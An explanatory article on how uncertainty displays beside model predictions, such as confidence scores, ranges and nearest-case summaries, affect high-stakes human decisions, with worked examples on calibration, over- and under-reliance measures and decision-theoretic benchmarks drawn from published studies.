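# How people use uncertainty displays when making high-stakes decisions with model support

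## What an uncertainty display shows

An uncertainty display is anything shown beside a model's prediction or recommendation about a case to help the user judge how far to trust that advice. In the UK, for example, general practitioners use the QRISK3 model to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems* (van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2020) describes how, on some ships, an operator supervises an autopilot while a second program warns when conditions call for a human to take over. If the operator steps in too late, a tanker may break its connection to an oil rig and spill oil into the sea.

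Models like these are sometimes wrong, and many don't help the user tell when. Researchers publish thousands of clinical prediction models every year. According to Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, most give a single figure for the patient's risk without showing how uncertain it is.

### One case, from the model to the decision

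A hypothetical patient, A, comes to hospital with symptoms of a serious disease that her doctor can't confirm today. One treatment helps people who have the disease, but its side effects are bad enough that nobody should take it unnecessarily.

The hospital's model receives A's age, blood pressure and some blood test results. It turns these measurements into a number, 60%, using internal settings already fixed by training on the records of past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. Because 60% is more than half, the advice is "disease present". The display's designer decides whether the screen shows the advice alone, the advice with the 60%, or much more. The doctor considers what is on the screen along with what she has learned from examining A, and then treats, waits or orders another test.

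Useful information can be lost at several points. The model may never compute it, the designer may leave it out of the display, or the doctor may misread it. Even if she understands it, it may make no difference because it isn't relevant to any choice she still has.

*Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, from the General Medical Council, which sets professional standards for UK doctors, makes doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. Those who created, tested and updated a tool remain responsible for that work. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* also makes doctors responsible for all clinical decisions. In the United States, the law also affects what the software shows. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria that such software must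 meet to avoid regulation as a device. One is that the software should let professionals independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation. A percentage alone seems to give them little to review.

### What the 60% means

A confidence score is a single number giving the model's estimate of how likely its advice is to be right. For a yes-or-no question, it follows directly from the estimated risk. A patient with a 60% risk gets the advice "disease present" with a score of 60%, and a patient with a 10% risk gets "disease absent" with a score of 90%. The meaning of a score also depends on the number of possible answers. *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Daling and colleagues, 2025) notes that 50% is a toss-up between two options but can mark a strong favourite among ten, since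 the other nine share the remaining half.

A confidence score applies to a single case and can differ greatly from the model's overall accuracy. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a model that sorts single heartbeats into four classes and gets 98.3% of its test cases right. Its accuracy is 99.6% on normal beats, which make up 89.3% of the data, but 70.4% on "fusion" beats, a rhythm disturbance that makes up 0.8%. A physician who knew only the overall accuracy would trust the model too much on fusion beats, where she most needed a warning.

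A confidence score may not match how often the advice is right. A program can display 60% beside advice that is right 90% of the time, or 30% of the time. If the scores are calibrated, advice with a score of 80% is right in about 80% of cases. Checking this requires many cases with known outcomes, because one patient's diagnosis can't show whether 80% was the right score.

Calibration is measured over a group, so a calibrated score can still be wrong for some of the patients in it. Suppose 1,000 patients get the advice "disease present" with a score of 60%, and 600 of them have the disease. The score is calibrated. But suppose 950 of them are ordinary patients, of whom 580 (61%) have the disease, and the other 50 have some unusual combination of features, and only 20 of those (40%) have it. The score is 20 percentage points too high for those 50, and a calibration check on the whole group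 would not reveal the error. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her particular case and is less interested in the average over everyone else.

### Two sources of doubt

A model's prediction can be uncertain because similar cases turn out differently (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks knowledge, for example when its training data contain few cases like this one (epistemic uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin flip and a translation question. Nobody can predict whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, however well they know the coin. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could look it up.

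Both kinds of uncertainty can appear in one clinical model. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* reports a model that estimates the probability that a person is sensitised to allergens from two blood markers, IgE (an antibody) and eosinophils (a kind of white blood cell). For people with mid-range IgE and normal eosinophils, the estimate is 0.443, which is near one half because the group contains both sensitised and non-sensitised people. Only 36 participants had low IgE and markedly raised eosinophils, so the interval around the estimate for that group is wide.

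### Patients A, B and C

To find past cases "like this one", a computer needs a measure of similarity, and many models produce one as a by-product. Before a neural network computes a score, it turns each patient's measurements into a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding works much like a town's latitude and longitude, and the model treats patients with nearly the same embedding alike. Embeddings usually have far more than two numbers, but a program can still compute the distance between them and find the past patients nearest to a new one.

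Two more patients, B and C, arrive on the same day as A. The model gives all three the same advice and the same 60%. For each patient, the program also retrieves the 50 most similar past patients, 30 of whom had the disease.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Disease among the 50 most similar past patients | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Distance to those patients | Close | All far away | Close |
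| What separates the 30 from the 20 | Nothing visible | Hardly matters at this distance | One blood measurement |
| Sensible next step | Weigh the costs | Distrust the number | Repeat the measurement |

A's 50 neighbours closely resemble her, and nothing in their records explains why some had the disease and others didn't. The 60% is probably about as good an estimate as these measurements allow, so the doctor still has to weigh the harm each mistake would do. If missing the disease does four times the harm of treating someone needlessly, then among 100 patients like A, treating nobody leaves 60 missed cases, or 240 units of harm, and treating everybody produces 40 needless treatments, or 40 units. The doctor should treat. If instead a needless treatment does twice the harm of a missed case, the totals are 60 units for holding off and 80 for treating, and the doctor should hold off. The two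 options do equal harm at a risk of 20% under the first assumption and about 67% under the second. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* stresses that such thresholds depend on the patient as well as the disease, because people differ in how they feel about the outcomes and the treatments.

The 50 patients on file who are most similar to B still differ from her a lot. Perhaps she has a rare combination of conditions, or comes from a population that the hospital seldom treats. The model has in effect extrapolated its 60% estimate from these patients, 30 of whom had the disease, so the estimate is weak evidence about her own risk. Riley and colleagues observe that risk estimates are more uncertain for people with uncommon combinations of characteristics, and that a very uncertain estimate can justify making the decision without the model. B's doctor would do better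 to rely on her own examination, a specialist's opinion or a test that doesn't depend on the model.

C's neighbours are close, like A's, but their outcomes follow a pattern. On one blood test, all 30 neighbours who had the disease had readings above 40, and all 20 who did not had readings below 40. C's reading is 41, and the test can easily be off by several units. A second reading of 50 would place her with the 30, and a reading of 32 would place her with the 20. A reading of 40 would leave the question open, but a repeat blood test is a small burden compared with treating the wrong person. Some real software also recommends further tests. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) presents SepsisLab, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), displays a range around the estimate, and lists the missing laboratory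 tests that would most reduce the uncertainty.

### Why one number cannot separate them

A and B get the same score because averaging removes the difference in how much their estimates vary. Five equally believable versions of the model, each fitted to a slightly different sample of the same records, might give 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62% for A, and 20, 45, 60, 80 and 95% for B. Both sets average 60%. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's coin example, someone certain that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias must both give heads a probability of one half.

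Some Bayesians argue that this loss is harmless. A doctor who must decide immediately whether to treat, they say, needs only a probability and a measure of how bad each outcome would be, not the source of the doubt. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that this may hold for a forced choice, but answer that people can often refuse to decide, delay the decision, or gather more information. B's doctor can call a specialist, and C's can redraw blood. The Bayesians' argument is stronger in an emergency with no time for either, though even then B's doctor may have a better estimate of her own than the one on the screen.

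The line between the two sources of doubt is also less firm than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a measurement can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks describe as irreducible, because two groups that overlap on one measurement can separate cleanly on two. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same observation. So A's doubt is irreducible only relative to what the hospital currently measures. If a researcher found a new marker that divided her neighbours, A would become a case like C. The model could also be at fault, if it treated patients as similar when they differ in a way a physician would notice. Researchers disagree about how to classify this kind of failure. *Position* (2025) explains that some call the error of a too-simple model irreducible because no amount of data will fix it, while others call it reducible because a better model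 would.

The usual description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove has a similar weakness, because it matters where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example with a hidden switch that is equally likely to be on or off. All the training data come from one place, where outcomes are coin flips regardless of the switch. The case to predict comes from another place, where the outcome always matches the switch's position. A million more records from the first place would not reduce the uncertainty about this case, but a single observation from the second would remove it. B's situation is similar. If one patient in 10,000 resembles her, another 1,000 routine records will most likely include nobody who does, whereas a few records from a clinic that specialises in such patients might help a great deal. But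 this afternoon her doctor can only look for other evidence about B herself.

### The displays

Designers have several ways of putting more than a score on the screen.

- A confidence score appears as a number such as 60%, or as a symbol that stands for it, such as a traffic light.
- A range gives a lower and an upper limit around the estimate, as when the CRASH tool for head injuries puts one hypothetical patient's risk of death or severe disability at 59%, with limits of 47.7% and 69.3%.
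- A distribution draws all the plausible values of the risk and how plausible each one is.
- A prediction set is a list of possible answers, built to contain the right one with a stated frequency, so that in the heart-disease model of *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* one answer on the list means a clear case and two an uncertain one.
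- Neighbourhood composition is the mix of known outcomes among the most similar past cases, here 30 with the disease and 20 without.
- A distance curve plots how far away those past cases lie, from the nearest outwards.
- A feature difference names a measurement on which the present case departs from similar cases with another outcome.
- A language model can mark doubt inside its written answer, for instance with a phrase such as "I'm not certain".

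A more detailed display does not necessarily distinguish the three patients. Van der Waa and colleagues propose a template sentence that counts the similar past cases for and against the advice, and it would be the same for A, B and C: 50 similar cases, with the advice correct in 30 and incorrect in 20. A distance curve would single out B, since hers starts high, but A and C would still look alike. To separate those two, the doctor needs the feature difference, which shows the blood test with its line at 40. A range might be wide for B and narrow for A if the method behind it detects the shortage of similar patients. It may not, because Young proves that separately trained networks can come to agree even though the uncertainty remains.

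## How calibration, over-reliance and decision quality are measured

A distance curve would show Patient B's doctor information that the 60% leaves out, but that doesn't prove she would decide better. To find out, researchers give people a display, record what they do with the advice, and score the results. The same behaviour can look like a large improvement, a small one or a decline, depending on which score they choose.

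### Calibration of the model's score

The most common measure of how far a model's scores depart from the real frequencies is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts past pieces of advice into bins by their confidence score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of advice that was right, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

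N is the total number of cases, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of advice in that bin that was right, and conf_b is the bin's average score. Suppose a model has given 200 pieces of advice.

| Scores in the bin | Cases | Average score | Advice right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 85 (85%) | 10 points |
| 70–80% | 60 | 75% | 45 (75%) | 0 points |
| 50–60% | 40 | 55% | 26 (65%) | 10 points |

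The ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 percentage points. The scores are too high where the model is most sure and too low where it is least sure. Someone who put all 200 cases into one bin would compare an average score of 81% with an accuracy of 78% and report an error of only 3 points, because the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel.

Narrower bins can't prevent every such cancellation. The 1,000 patients in the earlier example fall in the same bin however narrow it is, and their ECE is zero even though the score is wrong for 50 of them.

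A low ECE doesn't make a score useful either. If the model in the table put 78% beside every piece of advice, its ECE would be zero, but a doctor couldn't tell which advice to doubt. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate right advice from wrong.

### The user's confidence and the user's trust

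Users' confidence in their own answers can also be miscalibrated. A doctor who feels 90% sure of her diagnoses but gets 70% of them right is overconfident, and she will probably reject advice she should take. If she states her confidence as a percentage, researchers can calculate her ECE as they do the model's. Many experiments don't collect percentages. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), for example, asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A move from 4 to 5 shows that someone feels surer, but a 5 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of correct answers, so such ratings can't show whether the confidence is justified.

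A user's trust in a model's advice is calibrated if she relies on the advice more in the cases where it is more often right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, distinguish this from trusting the model more overall. Telling people that a model is very accurate can make them accept more of its advice without helping them separate good advice from bad. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers measured whether they relied on the model more when its score was higher. Some participants had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model before seeing its prediction, which is a stricter test of trust. The method works only if the scores are themselves calibrated, because otherwise a user could follow them and still trust the wrong advice. Zhang and colleagues checked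 that their scores were calibrated.

Questionnaires measure reliance poorly compared with observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the system tended to follow its recommendations, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants rated their trust almost the same whether or not they saw an explanation (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), although those who saw one switched to correct advice more often.

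### Following and rejecting advice

Suppose a model gives recommendations on 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and 80 of the recommendations are correct. Users who see display P follow 76 of the 80 correct recommendations and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. A second group, who see display Q, follow 68 of the correct ones and 6 of the wrong ones.

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that users accept, which is 16 out of 20 (80%) with P and 6 out of 20 (30%) with Q. Under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject, which is 4 out of 80 (5%) with P and 12 out of 80 (15%) with Q.

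Judged by over-reliance alone, Q is a triumph. Accuracy gives a more modest picture. When there are only two answers, a user who rejects wrong advice must end up with the right one, so P's users get 76 + 4 = 80 cases right and Q's users get 68 + 14 = 82. Compared with P's users, Q's accept 10 fewer wrong pieces of advice but throw away 8 more right ones. (With three or more possible answers, a user can reject wrong advice and still be wrong, so accuracy has to be counted separately.)

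*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this calculation. Its equations imply that final accuracy equals the model's own accuracy plus the share of correct rejections minus the share of mistaken ones. Q's users reject 26 pieces of advice, 14 of them correctly, so their accuracy is 2 points higher than the model's. P's users reject 8, 4 of them correctly, so they are as accurate as if they had accepted all the advice.

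Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that neither accuracy nor reliance is a sufficient measure by itself. Accuracy can rise merely because people follow more advice from a good model. In an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the model was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Zhang and colleagues point out that anything that made people more willing to accept the model's advice was bound to improve their accuracy in that experiment, and that every display tested made people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice.

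A combined score for appropriate reliance can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference could be due to chance, and there was no evidence that the explanations helped people recognise wrong advice.

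### Measures that need a first answer

To measure how advice changes a decision, researchers ask for an answer before they show the advice and then let the person revise it. The counts described so far can't be used to distinguish a doctor who drops her own correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one from a doctor who had already made the same mistake.

The switching rate is the share of cases in which users adopt the advice when it differs from their first answer. It doesn't measure whether they were right to switch, so Schemmer and colleagues propose two other measures. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on both.

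Suppose the users of P and Q had also answered before seeing the advice, and that both groups got 72 of the 100 cases right. The user's answer and the advice were both right in 56 cases and both wrong in 4; only the advice was right in 24, and only the user was right in 16. Suppose also that no one changes an answer that matches the advice. All the figures for the two displays follow from these assumptions.

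| Measure | Needs a first answer? | Display P | Display Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | No | 16/20 = 80% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Under-reliance | No | 4/80 = 5% | 12/80 = 15% |
| Final accuracy | No | 80/100 = 80% | 82/100 = 82% |
| Switching rate | Yes | 32/40 = 80% | 14/40 = 35% |
| Relative AI reliance | Yes | 20/24 = 83% | 12/24 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | Yes | 4/16 = 25% | 14/16 = 88% |

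Q's users accepted wrong advice six times, but in four of those cases they had already made the same mistake. They changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice only twice, compared with 12 times with P. This comparison is more relevant for a hospital worried that software will mislead good doctors.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance often move in opposite directions, so a study that reports one should report the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

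Schoeffer and colleagues note that people asked to answer before seeing the model's advice may anchor on that answer, and that in many real workplaces nobody makes an independent judgement before the advice appears. Such a study may measure how people revise an opinion when the real job is to form one with the advice already in view. But without a first answer, a researcher can't tell whether the advice persuaded someone or they would have agreed with it anyway. I don't see a design that avoids both problems with the same participants, though an experimenter could show some people the advice at once and ask others to answer first.

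### What the 2026 review found

Researchers haven't settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 experiments, among 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Of these, 16 reported accuracy and 13 reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Twenty collected participants' first answers in at least part of the study.

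The review sorts the studies by how they define reliance. Ten use what it calls the traditional view, in which accepting any wrong advice is over-reliance. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and exclude cases where the user's first answer and the advice agree. The remaining two define reliance by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful, and their terms conflict with those of the other studies. When a user replaces a wrong first answer with correct advice, Schemmer and colleagues call that correct AI reliance, while these two studies call it "beneficial over-reliance".

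The over-reliance rate also depends on the formula. Q's users have a rate of 30% if the researcher divides the wrong advice they accepted by all the wrong advice they saw (6/20). The rate is 12.5% (2/16) if only cases where the user's first answer was right count, as in the definition of Schemmer and colleagues. The review's appendix gives a third formula, which divides the right answers that users gave up by all the initial disagreements, for a rate of 5% (2/40). That formula doesn't match the traditional definition in the review's comparison of the three views. Over-reliance rates from different papers therefore can't be compared until the reader has checked which formula each paper used.

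### How often the advice is wrong

Experimenters often show people more wrong advice than the model would normally give, because otherwise they would have too few errors to study. The model that Schemmer and colleagues used was 86% accurate, but they picked the test cases so that half of its advice was wrong. This matters a great deal for accuracy. If a is the share of advice that is right, u is under-reliance and o is over-reliance, then in a two-choice task

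final accuracy = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − o).

If users of P and Q each kept the same rates of over-reliance and under-reliance regardless of the quality of the advice, the comparison would be as follows.

| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy with P | Accuracy with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 83.5% |

Q scores 20 points higher than the other display when half the advice is wrong, but 4 points lower when 90% is right. The two score the same when about 83% is right. A display that does well in an experiment where the model often fails could therefore make decisions worse in a clinic where the model rarely fails. The rates of over-reliance and under-reliance would probably change too, since people tend to follow a reliable model more, but the direction of the problem is clear enough. A study should report the two rates separately, so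 that a hospital can combine them with the error rate of its own model.

### When the errors have different costs

Accuracy treats a needless treatment and a missed disease as equally bad. Let C_FP be the cost of acting needlessly (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of missing a case that needed action (a false negative). If the probability of disease is p, treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and not treating has one of p × C_FN. Treating is better when

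p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

With costs of 1 and 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The same formula gives the thresholds of 20% and 67% for Patient A.

Weighting errors by their harm can reverse the ranking of P and Q. Suppose that all 100 pieces of advice were "disease present". Following wrong advice then means a needless treatment, and rejecting right advice means a missed case. P's users cause 16 × 1 + 4 × 9 = 52 units of harm, and Q's cause 6 × 1 + 12 × 9 = 114. Now suppose that all the advice was "disease absent". Following wrong advice then means a missed case, and rejecting right advice means a needless treatment, so the totals are 16 × 9 + 4 × 1 = 148 for P and 6 × 9 + 12 × 1 = 66 for Q. Q's users are two points more accurate in both situations, but they cause more than twice as much harm as P's in the first and less than half as much in the second.

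Differences in the harm caused by errors also complicate the definition of over-reliance and under-reliance. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of disease, and the model advises "disease absent" with a score of 80%. If missing the disease is nine times as harmful as treating a healthy patient, the doctor should treat any patient whose risk is above 10%, including this one. Four out of five such patients turn out to be healthy. In those cases, a study that compares the doctor's choice with the outcome will record under-reliance because she rejected correct advice, even though she made the best decision available to her.

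### The ideal decision-maker

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare real users with an imaginary user rather than judging them by hindsight. The imaginary user knows how often the advice and the first answer are right in each kind of case, reads everything on the screen correctly, and chooses whichever of the two has the better expected payoff. The benchmark is this user's result, and the baseline is the result the same user would get if they had to make one choice for all cases, either taking the advice or keeping the first answer.

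In the example of P and Q, with accuracy as the payoff, the baseline is 80, because always taking the advice gives 80 right answers and never taking it gives 72. Suppose both displays contain the same confidence score in different designs. Of the 40 disagreements, 20 have a high score, and the advice is right in 18 of them. The other 20 have a low score, and the advice is right in 6. The ideal user takes the advice when the score is high and keeps her own answer when it is low. She gets 18 + 14 of the disagreements right, plus the 56 cases where she and the model were both right, so the benchmark is 88.

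Guo and colleagues define over-reliance and under-reliance by comparing how often real and ideal users take the advice when they disagree with it. The ideal user switches in half of the disagreements. P's users switch in 80%, so by this standard they over-rely. Q's users switch in 35%, so they under-rely, even though they still accept 30% of the wrong advice.

They then split the shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from taking the advice too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from taking it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate how well an ideal user would do if she had to switch exactly as often as the real users. In the example, that user would get 83.2 cases right on average at either P's or Q's switching rate, so both groups lose 4.8 cases through how often they take the advice. P's users lose another 3.2 by taking it in the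 wrong cases and Q's users lose another 1.2, so Q's advantage comes entirely from better discrimination.

Applying the split to real data can change what a designer should do next. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with a model's help. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, had blamed over-reliance when explanations failed to improve performance. People did take the advice too often, but this accounted for little of the performance loss. Most of it came from taking the advice on the wrong questions, so warning users to be more sceptical would hardly have helped. In the hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, even an ideal user would have done barely better than someone who always followed the model, so the study could hardly have shown a benefit from combining people and the model.

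The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If each hotel review appears only a few times, fitting the data perfectly gives the ideal user knowledge that nobody could have had. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate for their main results, so the size of the gap between real and ideal users is less certain than its existence. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together, which gives a more cautious estimate.

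### Better presentation and new facts

A display can improve performance by giving people new information or by helping them use the information they already have. Comparison with an ideal user distinguishes these gains, because she already makes perfect use of a confidence score. Showing her 60% as an amber light, a bar or a sentence doesn't improve her decisions, and may worsen them if the new form is less precise. Guo and colleagues make a similar point about explanations computed from the case and the advice, which can't change the choice of someone who has already taken full account of both. In the example, P and Q have the same benchmark of 88, so the two-point difference between them is a gain from presentation.

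A display that adds facts can raise the benchmark. Suppose a third display also shows how far each case is from the model's training data, and this splits the 20 low-score disagreements into a group of 8, where the advice is right 5 times, and a group of 12, where it is right once. The ideal user now takes the advice in the group of 8, which raises her total from 88 to 90. If the split had instead produced two groups of 10, with the advice right 4 times in one and twice in the other, she would have kept her own answer in both and her total would have stayed at 88.

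Whether a fact counts as new depends on what the ideal user is assumed to know already. Guo and colleagues' ideal user sees every measurement and knows exactly how measurements, advice and outcomes are related. She would learn nothing from a distance curve, because a program computes it from the patient's measurements and the hospital's records. No doctor knows that much. A fairer ideal user for comparing displays would reason perfectly but have only the information a doctor could take in, and she would learn something from the curve.

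*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a piece of information V as R(V) − R(∅), where R(V) is the ideal user's expected payoff with V and R(∅) is her payoff without it. The paper's example is a choice about whether to carry an umbrella. She loses 50 if she carries one on a dry day and 100 if she is caught in the rain without one, so she should carry it when the chance of rain is above 50/150, or 33%. If it rains on 30% of days, she leaves the umbrella at home and loses 30 on average. Suppose half of all mornings are cloudy, and it rains after 50% of those and 10% of the others. If she looks at the sky first, she carries the umbrella only on cloudy mornings and her average loss falls to 17.5, so looking is worth 12.5. If it rained after 32% of cloudy mornings and 28% of the others, she would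 never carry the umbrella, and looking would be worth nothing.

Information is useful to someone who already has an opinion only if it improves on that opinion. Guo and colleagues define this added value as R(D ∪ V) − R(D), where D is the person's own decisions and V is the information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies this idea to choosing between models. A better score on a standard test shows that a model's output is worth more when used alone, but it may not add more to the person's judgment, because they may already know what the improved model has learned.

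These are all upper limits, and real users can fall far below them. In data on spotting fake videos, Guo and colleagues estimated that the model's predictions contained about 65% of the total value available. People's judgements contained about 15% when they worked alone and only about 30% when they had the model's help.

That leaves plenty of room for gains from better presentation, and the same paper reports one. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to guess house prices and then revise their guesses with help from one of two models. The models were about equally accurate, but one also used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants could make little sense of them, so it could add more to a person's own guess. Its advice reduced the average error by 6.24 percentage points, against 5.96 for the other model, a small difference with overlapping margins of error. Highlighting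 the features on which the better-informed model had most to add made more difference. People who saw the highlights along with a standard explanation reduced their error by 6.94 points, compared with 5.88 for the explanation alone and 5.96 for no explanation. The highlights added no facts about the house but showed people where to defer to the model. Because the researchers had built the disguised features into the task, the result shows that such a gain is possible but gives little indication of its size elsewhere.

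An experiment can also hide the value of a new fact by limiting what people can do. If the only choices are "treat" and "don't treat", even an ideal user would gain nothing from Patient C's feature difference, because the user couldn't repeat the blood test.

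## A single confidence score

Most models that choose among answers already compute a number that can be shown as a confidence score. A neural network deciding between three diagnoses first gives each a raw value, say 2, 1 and 0. To turn these values into probabilities, a program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each one, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their total, 11.11. The probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The screen then shows the first diagnosis as the advice and its probability, 67%, as the confidence score.

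This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that such advice is right 67% of the time, and neural networks often produce poorly calibrated scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with a network that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. They corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with how often advice with similar scores was right in cases left out of the training data.

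Suppose four equal groups of those cases have average raw scores of 65, 75, 85 and 95%, and the advice was right in 62, 70, 68 and 85% of them. The method never gives a higher raw score a lower corrected score, so it merges the two middle groups, and the corrected scores are 62, 69, 69 and 85%. If the model gives wrong advice with a very high raw score, that case will therefore still have one of the highest scores after correction.

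Designers also decide how to present the score. Zhang and colleagues rounded it and told people that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar individuals, so 76% and 84% both appeared as 8 out of 10. For law-school admission questions with four options, Bansal and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the two most likely answers added up to 100%. If a model gave those answers 40% and 20%, the screen would show 67% for the first. That answer has a 67% chance of being right only if the other two options are known to be wrong.

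### The user's cut-off

A doctor who disagrees with the advice has to turn the score into a choice. Suppose the question is yes or no, both answers are equally common, and her errors are unrelated to the model's. She thinks she is right with probability h, the score is c, and both figures are calibrated. Given that she and the model disagree, the chance that the advice is right is

c(1 − h) / [c(1 − h) + (1 − c)h].

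A decision-maker should switch to the model's answer if its score is higher than her own confidence, because the advice is then more likely to be right than wrong. If she is 70% sure and the score is 80%, the advice has a 63% chance of being right. If she is 90% sure and the score is still 80%, she should keep her answer.

The best cut-off therefore changes from case to case. A simpler habit is to trust only advice that scores above a fixed number, such as 80%, but this treats scores of 55% and 75% as the same and ignores how much the user knows about each case.

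There is some evidence that people do something like this. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, seeing the score made little difference to how often people used the model when the score was between 50% and 80%, but they used it much more when the score was above 80%. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) cites an older study by Antifakos and colleagues in which users wanted more information when the score fell below 50%. Neither result shows where any one person's cut-off is. If half the users had a cut-off of 70% and the other half had one of 90%, average use would rise in two steps, even though each user had only one cut-off.

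### Better-placed trust, but no better decisions

Zhang and colleagues recruited 72 people online for their income experiment. Each participant saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 census, such as age and occupation, and how many in 10 people with each attribute earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants judged 40 more. They gave their own answer first, then saw whatever their condition provided, and chose between their answer and the model's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

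Half the participants saw the score. Within each half, some saw the model's prediction, while others had to decide without it whether to hand over the case. The researchers also gave some people a model that lacked marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and told them it was missing. Each of the eight conditions had nine people. Every participant judged eight cases from each ten-point band of scores between 50% and 100%, so uncertain cases were more common than usual.

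The score helped people calibrate their trust in the model. People who saw the score used the model more often overall (p = 0.035), with the increase coming at high scores. Below 60%, they seemed to use the model slightly less than people who saw no score. People without the score relied on the model about equally whether its confidence was high or low. The effect held even for people who had to hand cases to the model without seeing its answer.

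Showing the confidence score made no detectable difference to accuracy. Participants' first answers were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. Bansal and colleagues' survey of earlier experiments puts the accuracy of assisted participants at 73%, so they would have done slightly better by accepting every model prediction.

Zhang and colleagues think the reason is that people and the model failed on the same cases. Participants were less accurate than the model in every band of scores, including the lowest. Low scores discouraged them from following advice that was still better, on average, than their own answers. At high scores, the advice was much more accurate than the average participant, but people mostly agreed with it already, so they had few answers to correct.

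The overlap between the user's errors and the model's limits what any display can achieve. If a user always ends up with either her first answer or the model's advice, she can't be right when both are wrong. The table shows three possible overlaps for a user who is right in 65 of 100 cases and a model that is right in 75.

| Overlap of errors | Both right | Only model right | Only user right | Both wrong | Highest possible accuracy |
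|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user also fails wherever the model fails | 65 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 75% |
| The errors are unrelated | 49 | 26 | 16 | 9 | 91% |
| No case defeats both | 40 | 35 | 25 | 0 | 100% |

To reach the last column, the user would have to know who was right in every disagreement, and a score is only a hint about this. If she has nothing else to go on, the score can help her beat the model only if her answers are better than the model's advice in some range of scores. The average participant had no such range, though someone who knew a particular trade well might have had one.

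Withholding marital status from the model made no clear difference to how often people used the model or to the overall accuracy of their decisions. Giving people a fact that the model lacks should reduce the overlap, but this fact gave them little advantage, since the model was 83% accurate without it and 84% accurate with it.

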